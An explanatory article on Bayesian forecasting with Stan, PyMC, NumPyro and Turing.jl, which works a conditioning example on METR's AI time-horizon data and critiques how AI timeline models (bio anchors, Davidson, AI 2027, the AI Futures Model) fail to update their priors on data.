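# Bayesian forecasting with probabilistic programming languages (Stan, PyMC, NumPyro and Turing.jl)

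## What Stan, PyMC and NumPyro add to forward simulation

Bayesian forecasting expresses a forecast as a probability distribution and revises it by Bayes' rule when new data arrive. The forecaster writes a model of how some quantity behaves and gives each unknown number in it a range of plausible values. Observed data then shift and narrow those ranges. This last step used to take most of the work. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) recall that each change to a model often meant the painful task of writing a new inference algorithm for that model alone.

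In a probabilistic programming language, a program states a probability model and a general engine infers the model's unknowns from data. A simulation in a spreadsheet or ordinary Python does not do this inference. Stan is a standalone language of this kind, PyMC and NumPyro are Python libraries, and Turing.jl is a Julia library.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A parameter is a number in the model whose value the forecaster does not know, such as the yearly growth rate of some measure of AI ability. Statisticians write the parameters together as θ and the observed data as y. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution the forecaster gives to the parameters before using the data in hand. The likelihood, p(y|θ), is the probability that the model gives to the observed data for each value of the parameters. The posterior, p(θ|y), is the distribution of the parameters after the update. Bayes' rule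 connects them:

p(θ|y) ∝ p(y|θ) p(θ)

The probability of a parameter value given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given that value, times the value's probability before the data were observed. Growth rates that make the observed data relatively likely therefore become more probable, and the others become less so. Statisticians call this update conditioning on the data.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the right-hand side into a proper distribution, one must divide it by its integral over all possible parameter values. This integral has a closed-form solution for a few convenient pairs of prior and likelihood, such as the pair van de Meent and colleagues use for a coin of unknown bias. Most models have no such solution, so the practical approach is to draw a large sample from the posterior without computing the integral.

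Forecasters usually care less about the parameters than about future observations. The predictive distribution is the distribution of data the model would generate, accounting for uncertainty in the parameters. It is called the prior predictive distribution when the parameter values are drawn from the prior, and the posterior predictive distribution when they are drawn from the posterior.

### What the program contains and what comes back

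Here is a complete Stan program for the example that the rest of this section uses. It has one unknown, a growth rate g in doublings per year, and a list of measurements y taken at times t.

```
data {
  int<lower=0> N;
  vector[N] t;   // years since the starting date
  vector[N] y;   // doublings above the starting level
}
parameters {
  real g;        // doublings per year
}
model {
  g ~ normal(1.75, 0.6);
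  y ~ normal(g * t, 0.5);
}
```

The first line of the model block gives g a normal prior with mean 1.75 and standard deviation 0.6. The second line gives the likelihood, in which each measurement equals g times the elapsed time, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The program doesn't specify how to find g. In *Stan: A Probabilistic Programming Language*, Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues describe such a program as defining a log probability function over the parameters, conditioned on the data. Stan uses that function to draw several thousand values of g from the posterior. We can then answer questions about g, or about anything that depends on it, by counting draws.

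Without the last line of the model block, the Stan program no longer uses the data. It still returns thousands of values of g, but they come from the prior, and every forecast built on them rests on the forecaster's initial judgment. This is forward Monte Carlo, which draws parameter values from their priors and simulates the outcomes without ever comparing them with data. Almost any programming language can do it, since almost all have random-number generators. Van de Meent and colleagues call languages used this way "stochastic simulation languages" and reserve the term "probabilistic programming language" for those that also have a construct for conditioning and an evaluator that carries it out.

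Forward Monte Carlo simulation shows how several uncertain inputs combine, and a forecaster with no relevant data can do no better. But the spread of its output comes entirely from the spread of its inputs, so new measurements don't affect the forecast unless someone revises the priors by hand.

### METR's time horizon

The worked example needs a quantity to forecast, and the one that recurs in recent debate about AI progress is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock,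 then runs AI agents on the same tasks several times each. For each AI model it fits an S-shaped curve,

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

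A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running page of results, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person used for comparison is new to the work, more like a fresh contractor than an employee who knows the codebase.

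### The date of a one-month horizon, worked by hand

A forecaster might want to know when the 50% horizon will reach 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as one month of work. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025 and whose horizon METR put at 60 minutes, and assumes steady exponential growth from there. Going from 60 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 167, or 7.38 doublings, so the date depends only on the growth rate g.

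The prior is Normal(1.75, 0.6) doublings per year, centred on a doubling time of 209 days, close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025. Its spread is a judgment and is deliberately wide. The middle 90% of the prior covers doubling times from about 133 to 479 days, while their 95% interval was 166 to 240 days.

Forward Monte Carlo consists only of drawing many values of g, dividing 7.38 by each, and adding each result to February 2025. The median date is May 2029, and 90% of the simulated dates fall between November 2027 and October 2034.

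The example's four later models, listed below, come from a table of revised horizons that METR published in January 2026 (METR, 2026). The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours.

| AI model | Release date | Years since start (t) | 50% horizon, minutes | METR's 95% interval | Doublings above 60 minutes (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 0.140 | 121 | 74–201 | 1.01 |
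| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 0.238 | 101 | 58–170 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0.449 | 214 | 117–480 | 1.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 0.747 | 320 | 170–729 | 2.42 |

The likelihood can distinguish between growth rates even with four data points. A rate of 1.75 makes these four values improbable because it predicts about 150 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A rate of 2.95 makes them about 112 times as probable. The prior made 2.95 only 0.14 times as plausible as 1.75, because 2.95 is two standard deviations from the center of the prior. Multiplying the two ratios makes 2.95 about 15 times as plausible as 1.75 after seeing the data.

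To do the same for every value of g at once, use the fact that a normal prior and a normal likelihood give a normal posterior, and that their precisions (one over the variance) add:

- The prior has precision 1/0.6² = 2.778.
- The data have precision Σt²/0.5² = 0.8365/0.25 = 3.346.
- The growth rate that fits the data best, ignoring the prior, is Σty/Σt² = 2.949/0.8365 = 3.526 doublings per year, a doubling every 104 days.
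- The posterior precision is 2.778 + 3.346 = 6.124, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√6.124 = 0.40.
- The posterior mean is (2.778 × 1.75 + 3.346 × 3.526)/6.124 = 2.72.

So the posterior for g is about Normal(2.72, 0.40). Its mean is a weighted average, with 45% of the weight on the prior and 55% on the data. Each percentile of g converts directly into a date.

| | Prior only (forward simulation) | After conditioning |
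|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, doublings per year | Normal(1.75, 0.60) | Normal(2.72, 0.40) |
| Median doubling time | 209 days | 134 days |
| Median date of a 167-hour horizon | May 2029 | November 2027 |
| 90% interval for that date | November 2027 to October 2034 | May 2027 to September 2028 |

The posterior median is the date that was the early end of the prior interval, and the long tail into the 2030s is gone. The posterior doubling time of 134 days is close to the 131 days that METR's January release gave for models since 2023. The same release gave 89 days for models since 2024.

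The posterior predictive distribution gives the toy model a forecast that can be checked against measurements. For early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the distribution has a median time horizon of about six hours and a 90% interval of roughly three to twelve. In a later analysis, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, at the upper edge of that interval, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded tasks whose text is public.

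### Why the interval is too narrow

The range of May 2027 to September 2028 is too narrow to believe because the model treats several uncertain things as certain.

The starting point is the worst of them, because the toy model fixes Claude 3.7 Sonnet at exactly 60 minutes, while METR's own 95% interval runs from 32 to 106. Treating the 60 minutes as a fifth measurement, with the same noise as the others, changes g to about Normal(2.19, 0.49), delays the median date to April 2028, and widens the 90% interval to between July 2027 and about December 2029. The estimates shift as well as widen because all four later AI models are well above the starting value. If that value is fixed, only faster growth can explain the gap, but if it is uncertain, 60 minutes may also have been an underestimate.

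The model also fixes the noise at a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. This is in line with METR's intervals, but at 1.0 the posterior mean falls back to 2.16. The model also treats the four errors as independent, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between AI models, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's score. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. Another weakness is that two thirds of the data's information about g comes from Claude Opus 4.5 alone, because it is furthest from the start.

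The model also allows only one curve shape. If growth is speeding up or levelling off, no value of g is right, but the posterior will still be concentrated around the value that fits best. A later section covers other curve shapes.

METR also revised the input values in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made every fitted curve too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent models' values by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. If Claude Opus 4.5's value fell by the full 20% and nothing else changed, the posterior mean in the fixed-start model would drop from 2.72 to 2.56 and the median date would move to January 2028. The target is far outside what METR can currently measure. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours.

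### Conditioning without a special language

A forward simulator can condition on data with a few extra lines of code, at least in small problems. Smith and Gelfand (1991), in *Bayes Theorem from a Sampling-Resampling Perspective*, describe two ways to turn a sample from the prior into one from the posterior, partly to help teach students put off by the calculus.

One method, rejection sampling, draws a value of g from the prior and computes the likelihood of the data at that value. It accepts the draw with probability equal to that likelihood divided by the highest likelihood any value of g could reach, and otherwise discards it. The accepted draws are exact draws from the posterior. In the horizon example about 6% are accepted, so 10,000 prior draws leave about 600.

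The other is importance weighting, also called likelihood weighting. It keeps every draw but weights each in proportion to its likelihood, so draws that explain the data better count for more in the averages. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) proves that, when the program observes some of its own random variables directly, these weighted averages converge to the right answer as the number of draws grows.

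The standard measure of how well weighting worked is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to one. It equals the number of draws when the weights are equal and falls to about one when a single weight dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that it is roughly N/ρ, where N is the number of draws and ρ measures how far the posterior lies from the prior. The paper's formula for normal distributions gives ρ of about 6.5 in the horizon example, so about 15% of the draws are effective. A laptop can quickly simulate enough extra draws to compensate.

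A cruder version needs no formula for the likelihood. It simulates a whole data set from each draw and keeps the draws whose simulated data match the real data. Keeping only exact matches would give true posterior draws, as *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation* explains, but with continuous measurements almost no draws would match exactly. Practitioners therefore accept near misses, which give only an approximate posterior. Even this takes many simulations. If a match in the horizon example means that all four simulated horizons land within 10% of METR's values, only about one run in 12,000 qualifies. A fifth measurement would reduce that fraction further.

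Weighting makes better use of its draws, but it also breaks down as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a model had ten independent growth rates, each with its own four measurements like those above. The factors ρ multiply, so five such rates would need about 11,000 draws for every effective one, and ten would need about 130 million. In practice, one draw out of millions gets nearly all the weight, and the estimated posterior is effectively a single point, the draw that fits the data least badly. Researchers call this weight collapse.

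More precise measurements make the problem worse because they concentrate the posterior in a small region that prior draws seldom hit. Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that, as the noise shrinks, ρ grows in inverse proportion to the noise raised to the number of measured quantities. Halving the noise therefore eventually doubles the draws required when there is one measured quantity and multiplies them by 32 when there are five. They checked this in a simulated problem with five unknowns and five measurements, repeating each setting 400 times. When they increased the number of draws as the fourth power of one over the noise, single weights still came to dominate. With the sixth power, this became much rarer.

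Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a fairly general setting, the necessary and sufficient number of draws is about the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the horizon example, that is about four draws. The number can grow quickly as parameters are added, because the divergences of independent parameters add up and the required draws therefore multiply.

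Real forecasting models quickly reach the point where forward simulation needs too many draws. METR's curve has two unknowns for each AI model, h and β, and its January release covered 14 AI models. METR fits each one separately. A joint Bayesian version, in which data on one AI model could inform estimates for the others, would have at least 28 parameters. If each parameter only doubled the number of draws required, the total would be about 270 million for each effective draw.

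The main sampler in Stan, PyMC, NumPyro and Turing.jl is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, covered below. It avoids the problem by using the slope of the log probability function to move through the region where the posterior is concentrated, instead of starting from the prior. This makes it routine to fit a model with 28 parameters, or several hundred, and it is why the program above needs only one extra line to take account of the data.

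## Why most AI timeline models sample from priors and never update them

The best-known AI timeline models mostly omit that extra line. Their builders run forward Monte Carlo simulations and publish the spread of dates. Saying that the models never update is a slight exaggeration, because one below applies Bayes' rule to a single fact, all of them contain some numbers that researchers estimated from data, and several authors revise their inputs by hand as news comes in.

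### What each model samples, fits and assumes

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers could afford enough computation to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her main uncertain quantity was the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) that training would take, which she guessed by analogy with biology, for instance with the computation that a human brain performs. She spread 90% of her probability over these analogies and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. She set these weights by judgment, and also used judgment to adjust the past trends on which she based hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She entered core inputs among these as single values. The median date was about 2050.

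Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model keeps the compute threshold and adds a feedback loop, in which AI takes over part of AI research and so speeds up the development of its successors. The loop needs more parameters. Davidson put the training requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP, in line with Cotra. He also judged that going from 20% of tasks automated to 100% takes 10,000 times more effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), based on seven considerations that included how animal behaviour changes with brain size. The parameter closest to a fitted value is the return on software research, where each doubling of research input gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which fits Epoch's estimates from past software. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, reports that Davidson's model with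 his own settings gives 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can. Epoch's GATE model uses the same kind of threshold and feedback loop, and its median settings give AGI in 2034.

Epoch's Direct Approach, from 2023, starts with a curve that DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 language models, relating training compute to how well a model predicts text. Epoch's forecasters used it to estimate how much text a judge would have to read before telling an AI's scientific writing from a scientist's. If the answer is longer than a scientific paper, they treat the AI as able to do science. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the two inputs that users set by judgment, as percentiles: how much slower a human judge is than a perfect one, and how long the convincing text must be. Together these give a distribution for the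 FLOP required. The forecasters then conditioned this distribution on the fact that no training run had yet produced transformative AI, though the largest had used about 10²⁵ FLOP, which shifted it towards larger requirements. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

The timelines forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's entire programming staff, much faster. The simpler of its two versions extends METR's time-horizon trend. Each run draws a doubling time, the time horizon needed to reach the milestone, and an amount by which AI speeds up research. METR's measurements informed the doubling time, and the forecasters set the rest by judgment. With every parameter at its median, the coder arrives in January 2027 if successive doublings get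 faster and in September 2028 if they don't. The dates in the story came from a different source. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland said they were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

The AI Futures Model replaced that forecast in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The model also simulates compute, research staff and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. Lifland and his coauthors write that data support only some of the parameter values and "the rest are intuitive guesses". Each samples from his own distributions and then adjusts the output. Lifland's runs had a median of late 2030, but he published mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages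 of training data.

### Models that do learn from data

Davidson's earlier report on "semi-informative priors", from 2021, is fully Bayesian. It treats each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded the field, as a trial that could have produced AGI and didn't. If f is the chance of success that the forecaster would have given the first year, then after n failures the chance for the next year is

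1/(1/f + n).

With f = 1/300 and 64 failures up to 2020, the yearly chance falls to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Davidson also counted trials by growth in researchers and in compute, and his central estimate was about 8%. The update is legitimate but small, because 64 years of failure barely lower a chance that was already small.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a random growth process to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the data most probable and needs no prior. In the median path, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that steady growth isn't a safe default, not as a literal prediction. In their 2024 survey of ways to estimate idea production, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho use regression, maximum likelihood and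 Bayesian inference to estimate how research effort turns into better technology, in cases ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software. They estimate the return on research that drives the feedback loop in Davidson's takeoff model, so their work is the natural source for a posterior on it. But they don't forecast a date for AGI.

### The case for leaving the priors alone

Davidson's 2021 report shows that the absence of AGI so far is itself an observation, though a weak one, so models do have something to condition on. The Direct Approach, for example, put a 10% chance on transformative AI arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance on it arriving by 2033. It didn't arrive by 2025, and removing that 10% lowers the chance of arrival by 2033 to (50 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 44%. Data on compute, time horizons and revenue are far more useful. A simulated run that ends in AGI also implies a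 level of each for 2026, and forecasters can give less weight to runs that get those levels wrong.

Measurements like these may still leave the decisive parameters untouched. Suppose that AGI is D orders of magnitude of effective compute away and the industry covers g orders of magnitude a year, so that the waiting time is D/g. Data on past growth depend only on g. If the prior treats D and g as independent, then

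p(D, g | y) ∝ p(y | g) p(g) p(D),

and D keeps its prior distribution however much data arrive. If both contribute equally to the spread of the waiting time on a log scale, perfect knowledge of g would reduce that spread by only 29%. The problem is real in the AI Futures Model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

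However, data can move the centre of a forecast a long way even when they hardly narrow it. The compute-based models are the best test of this because they include assumed growth rates that Epoch later measured. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch's figures, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses his comparison to review Cotra's forecast too. Epoch found that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, with computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold. The review puts the earlier expectation at 3.6-fold overall, while the default settings of Davidson's interactive model imply about 2.5-fold. Effective compute takes two and a half years to grow tenfold at the 2.5-fold rate, but about one year at the 10.7-fold rate.

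Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they put algorithmic progress at roughly 30% a year when it was 200%. Cotra had warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source covered six image-recognition systems, on which the compute needed to reach a fixed score had halved about every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a transformative system, and 30% a year corresponds to a halving every 32 months. Epoch later measured a halving every seven or eight months, so a strict fit to the image data in 2020 would have closed only about a third of the gap on a log scale. The data came from an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large gains.

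Much better data were available by 2025, but Cotra's model had no mechanism for updating on them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that it treated core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values. In Bayesian terms, a single value is a prior of zero width, which no amount of data can move. If the prior for g instead has a mean of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5-fold) and a standard deviation of 0.2, and Epoch's 10.7-fold is treated as a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior mean is about 8-fold growth a year. With an overconfident prior whose standard deviation was 0.05, it would be only 3.4-fold.

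When Crox recalculated Davidson's model with the new growth rates alone, full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That cut alone gives 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. He settled on roughly 2030 after averaging a central, a fast and a slow scenario. About half of the move therefore comes from measured growth. The rest depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox had to guess, and his scenarios ranged from 1% to 10%.

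Double counting is a subtler objection. A forecaster who chose a prior in 2025 had already seen METR's trend, and conditioning on the same trend would use it twice. In the worked example of the previous section, entering the four horizons twice would raise the growth rate from 2.72 to 3.01 doublings a year and cut its standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.32, with no new information. But the danger only applies to old data. If two sets of data are independent given the parameters, the posterior from the earlier set can serve as the prior for the later one:

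p(θ | y₁, y₂) ∝ p(y₂ | θ) p(θ | y₁).

A distribution Lifland wrote down in December 2025 can't reflect a time horizon that METR measured in February 2026, so to avoid counting data twice he only has to date his priors and condition on later measurements.

Expert judgment raises a different problem, since nobody knows the process that generates it. METR's time horizons come with error bars, but a researcher's hunch that AI makes programmers twice as fast doesn't, and a likelihood for it would be another guess. In the neighbouring field of AI risk models, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recognises the advantage of Bayesian updating as new benchmark results and incidents arrive, but also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts. However, forecasters can put judgment into the prior and use only measurements in the likelihood.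 They also already reason about the errors in reported opinions. Kokotajlo notes that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that the growth rate of their estimates is still informative unless the bias itself is growing. His argument describes a measurement model that would take one or two lines in Stan.

Finally, the simulators take a lot of computation to fit. They have many parameters and no simple formula for the likelihood, and reweighting prior draws breaks down as the number of parameters grows. A later section covers methods for this case. Another option is to fit a smaller model, such as the three-parameter one from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, which they describe as giving similar results to their full model.

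Only one of the five objections, that the data don't inform some parameters, is a reason to expect little from conditioning, and even then the growth rates were worth updating.

### Updating by hand

The AI Futures Project does respond to evidence, but it says that improvements in modelling changed its views more than new data did in its biggest revision in December 2025. The new model's median for full coding automation was 3 to 5 years later than the old one's. Of a five-year difference between the two models at their median settings, the project attributes about two years to a weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone, partly because the old model had a bug and partly because it assumed, without the team noticing, that software progress doesn't get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting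 the compute that experiments need. New parameter estimates added the last year, including 0.6 years because horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than predicted. Conditioning the old model on more data would have narrowed its distribution without correcting its structure.

The 2026 revisions mostly changed parameters. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the current doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. They cited METR's new task suite, newly tested models and a reassessment of old data points. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An explicit likelihood would have worked well for updating the doubling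 time. The change to the required horizon was pure judgment, because no likelihood in their model connects an impressive product to that horizon.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two more ways to place the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the three-parameter version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U₀ is uplift today, U* the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and d the doubling time, the wait is

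d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1)).

The first row below uses Kokotajlo's medians, and each other row replaces one of them with another value from the post. The formula gives the dates, counting from 16 August 2026.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months (from Anthropic staff surveys) | 20x | November 2027 |
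| 2x | 5 months | 32x (median in the full model) | September 2028 |
| 1.04x (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 20x | April 2030 |

Current uplift matters most here, and people can measure it. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2x by weighing a METR study (1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low), an Anthropic staff survey (4x) and a colleague's private estimate (1.7x for AI research labour generally). Some of the growth behind the survey-based doubling time may come from a change of method, because the earlier survey figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

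Each author then assigns weights to the three methods, and the model mixes their forecasts. A Bayesian mixture would base the weights on how well each method had predicted the data. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that the three methods gave nearly the same date when he had guessed the parameters without calculating the result. But all three rely on the same projections of compute and research labour, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The authors also admit that they may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his uplift values. There is little outside checking to catch such bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human review, lists independent validation of influential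 models among the things the field lacks.

Brendan Halstead's adjustment in the August post comes closest to conditioning. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80% and reweighted the simulated runs to match. If he adjusted only for those two dates, a run with an arrival before 2030 would count 0.86 times, one between 2030 and 2035 once, and one after 2035 twice. This is the same arithmetic as importance weighting, and the effective sample size would be about 90% of the number of runs. Philosophers call it Jeffrey conditioning. But the weights come from Halstead's opinion about the answer, whereas Bayes' rule would set them by how well each run fit the data.

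The group also compares events with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast one month earlier because of this.

When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast, an author at the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", though it could easily widen. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

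Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | y)] + Var(E[θ | y]).

Bayesian updating can't increase a parameter's variance on average, although a surprising observation can widen a particular distribution. Resetting parameters by hand can increase the average variance.

### The update of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, before 2029. All of them now expect one in 2027, unless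 developers deliberately slow down.

An estimate with a range is easy to turn into a likelihood. If METR's range is a 90% interval, symmetric on a log scale, then a simulated run in which progress is now 1.3 times the historical rate gets about a quarter of the weight of a run at twice the rate. The update is clear but not overwhelming, and its effect on the forecast date depends on how many runs had already reached such speeds by late 2026.

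Critics disagree about whether the group overreacted or reacted late. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that many of the November revisions look like people correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. A Bayesian forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, and the group's forecasts moved earlier in April, August and November. If both directions were equally likely, three moves in the same direction would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of slow updating.

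Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues for an update in the opposite direction. He cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, which show much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or AI 2027 implied. His figures cover OpenAI and Google, while METR's estimate covers Anthropic, which has published less detailed data on its own use. A model that conditioned on both would need one parameter for the difference between companies and another for the difference between benchmark tasks and everyday work.

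## Checking a model's predictions before and after it sees data

Conditioning a model on data shows which parameter values are most plausible under that model, but not whether the model itself is wrong. An easy way to look for problems is to simulate data from the model and examine them. Modellers can do this before fitting, using parameter values drawn from the priors, and again afterwards, using values drawn from the posterior.

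### Fake data from the priors

A prior predictive check draws parameter values from their priors and simulates a data set from each draw. The modeler then judges whether data like these could occur, which requires some knowledge of the subject but no measurements.

Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, demonstrate prior predictive checks on a model that estimates fine-particle air pollution around the world from satellite readings, calibrated against 2,980 ground monitors. They first tried very wide priors, which statisticians sometimes recommend as "vague" because they seem to assume little, but the simulated concentrations were impossible. They then centred the priors on the assumption that the satellite is roughly right. This gave far more plausible data, though a few simulated values still exceeded 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, which is extremely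 high. They accept this because they think the simulations should cover every plausible data set, including extreme ones, and put no weight on impossible ones.

The same thing happens with growth rates. With a seemingly harmless prior of Normal(0, 10) doublings per year, the time horizon grows or shrinks more than a thousandfold within a year in about a third of simulations. The Normal(1.75, 0.6) prior from the first section does better. For the release date of Claude Opus 4.5, 90% of its simulated horizons fall between about 70 and 319 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes, roughly at the top of that range.

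Predictive checks differ from sensitivity analysis, although people often confuse the two. In sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes an assumption and records how far the forecast moves. This shows which assumptions affect the forecast, but a forecast can hold steady under every change even when the model simulates absurd data.

Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, define prior elicitation as a structured process for drawing out an expert's knowledge and turning it into probability distributions. They think few modellers use it because the methods cover only some kinds of model, the tools don't connect to languages such as Stan, and the field has no famous successes. They also observe that some parameters, such as the weight of a star, mean something outside their model, while others make sense only inside it. METR's doubling time has a meaning outside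 the model, but it is much harder to have an opinion about the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Simulated data help because an expert can look at the horizons that a given percentage produces.

### A curve that reaches infinity

That percentage drives the timelines forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025. In 40–45% of its runs the time horizon grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months at the median. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the shortening α. Then n doublings take

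T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α.

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks to zero and the total approaches T₀/α. With these numbers that is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. Solving for n gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α)).

For α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.58. The table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. The table leaves out the other source of acceleration in the forecast, AI speeding up AI research, which brings all the dates forward.

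| Months after the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 working years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 working years | 161 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

The starting horizon H₀ doesn't appear in T₀/α. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, made this a central objection, pointing out that the curve would reach infinity on the same day even if AI started with a horizon of one nanosecond. A Reddit user had tried something similar by lowering the starting horizon in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs didn't use this curve.

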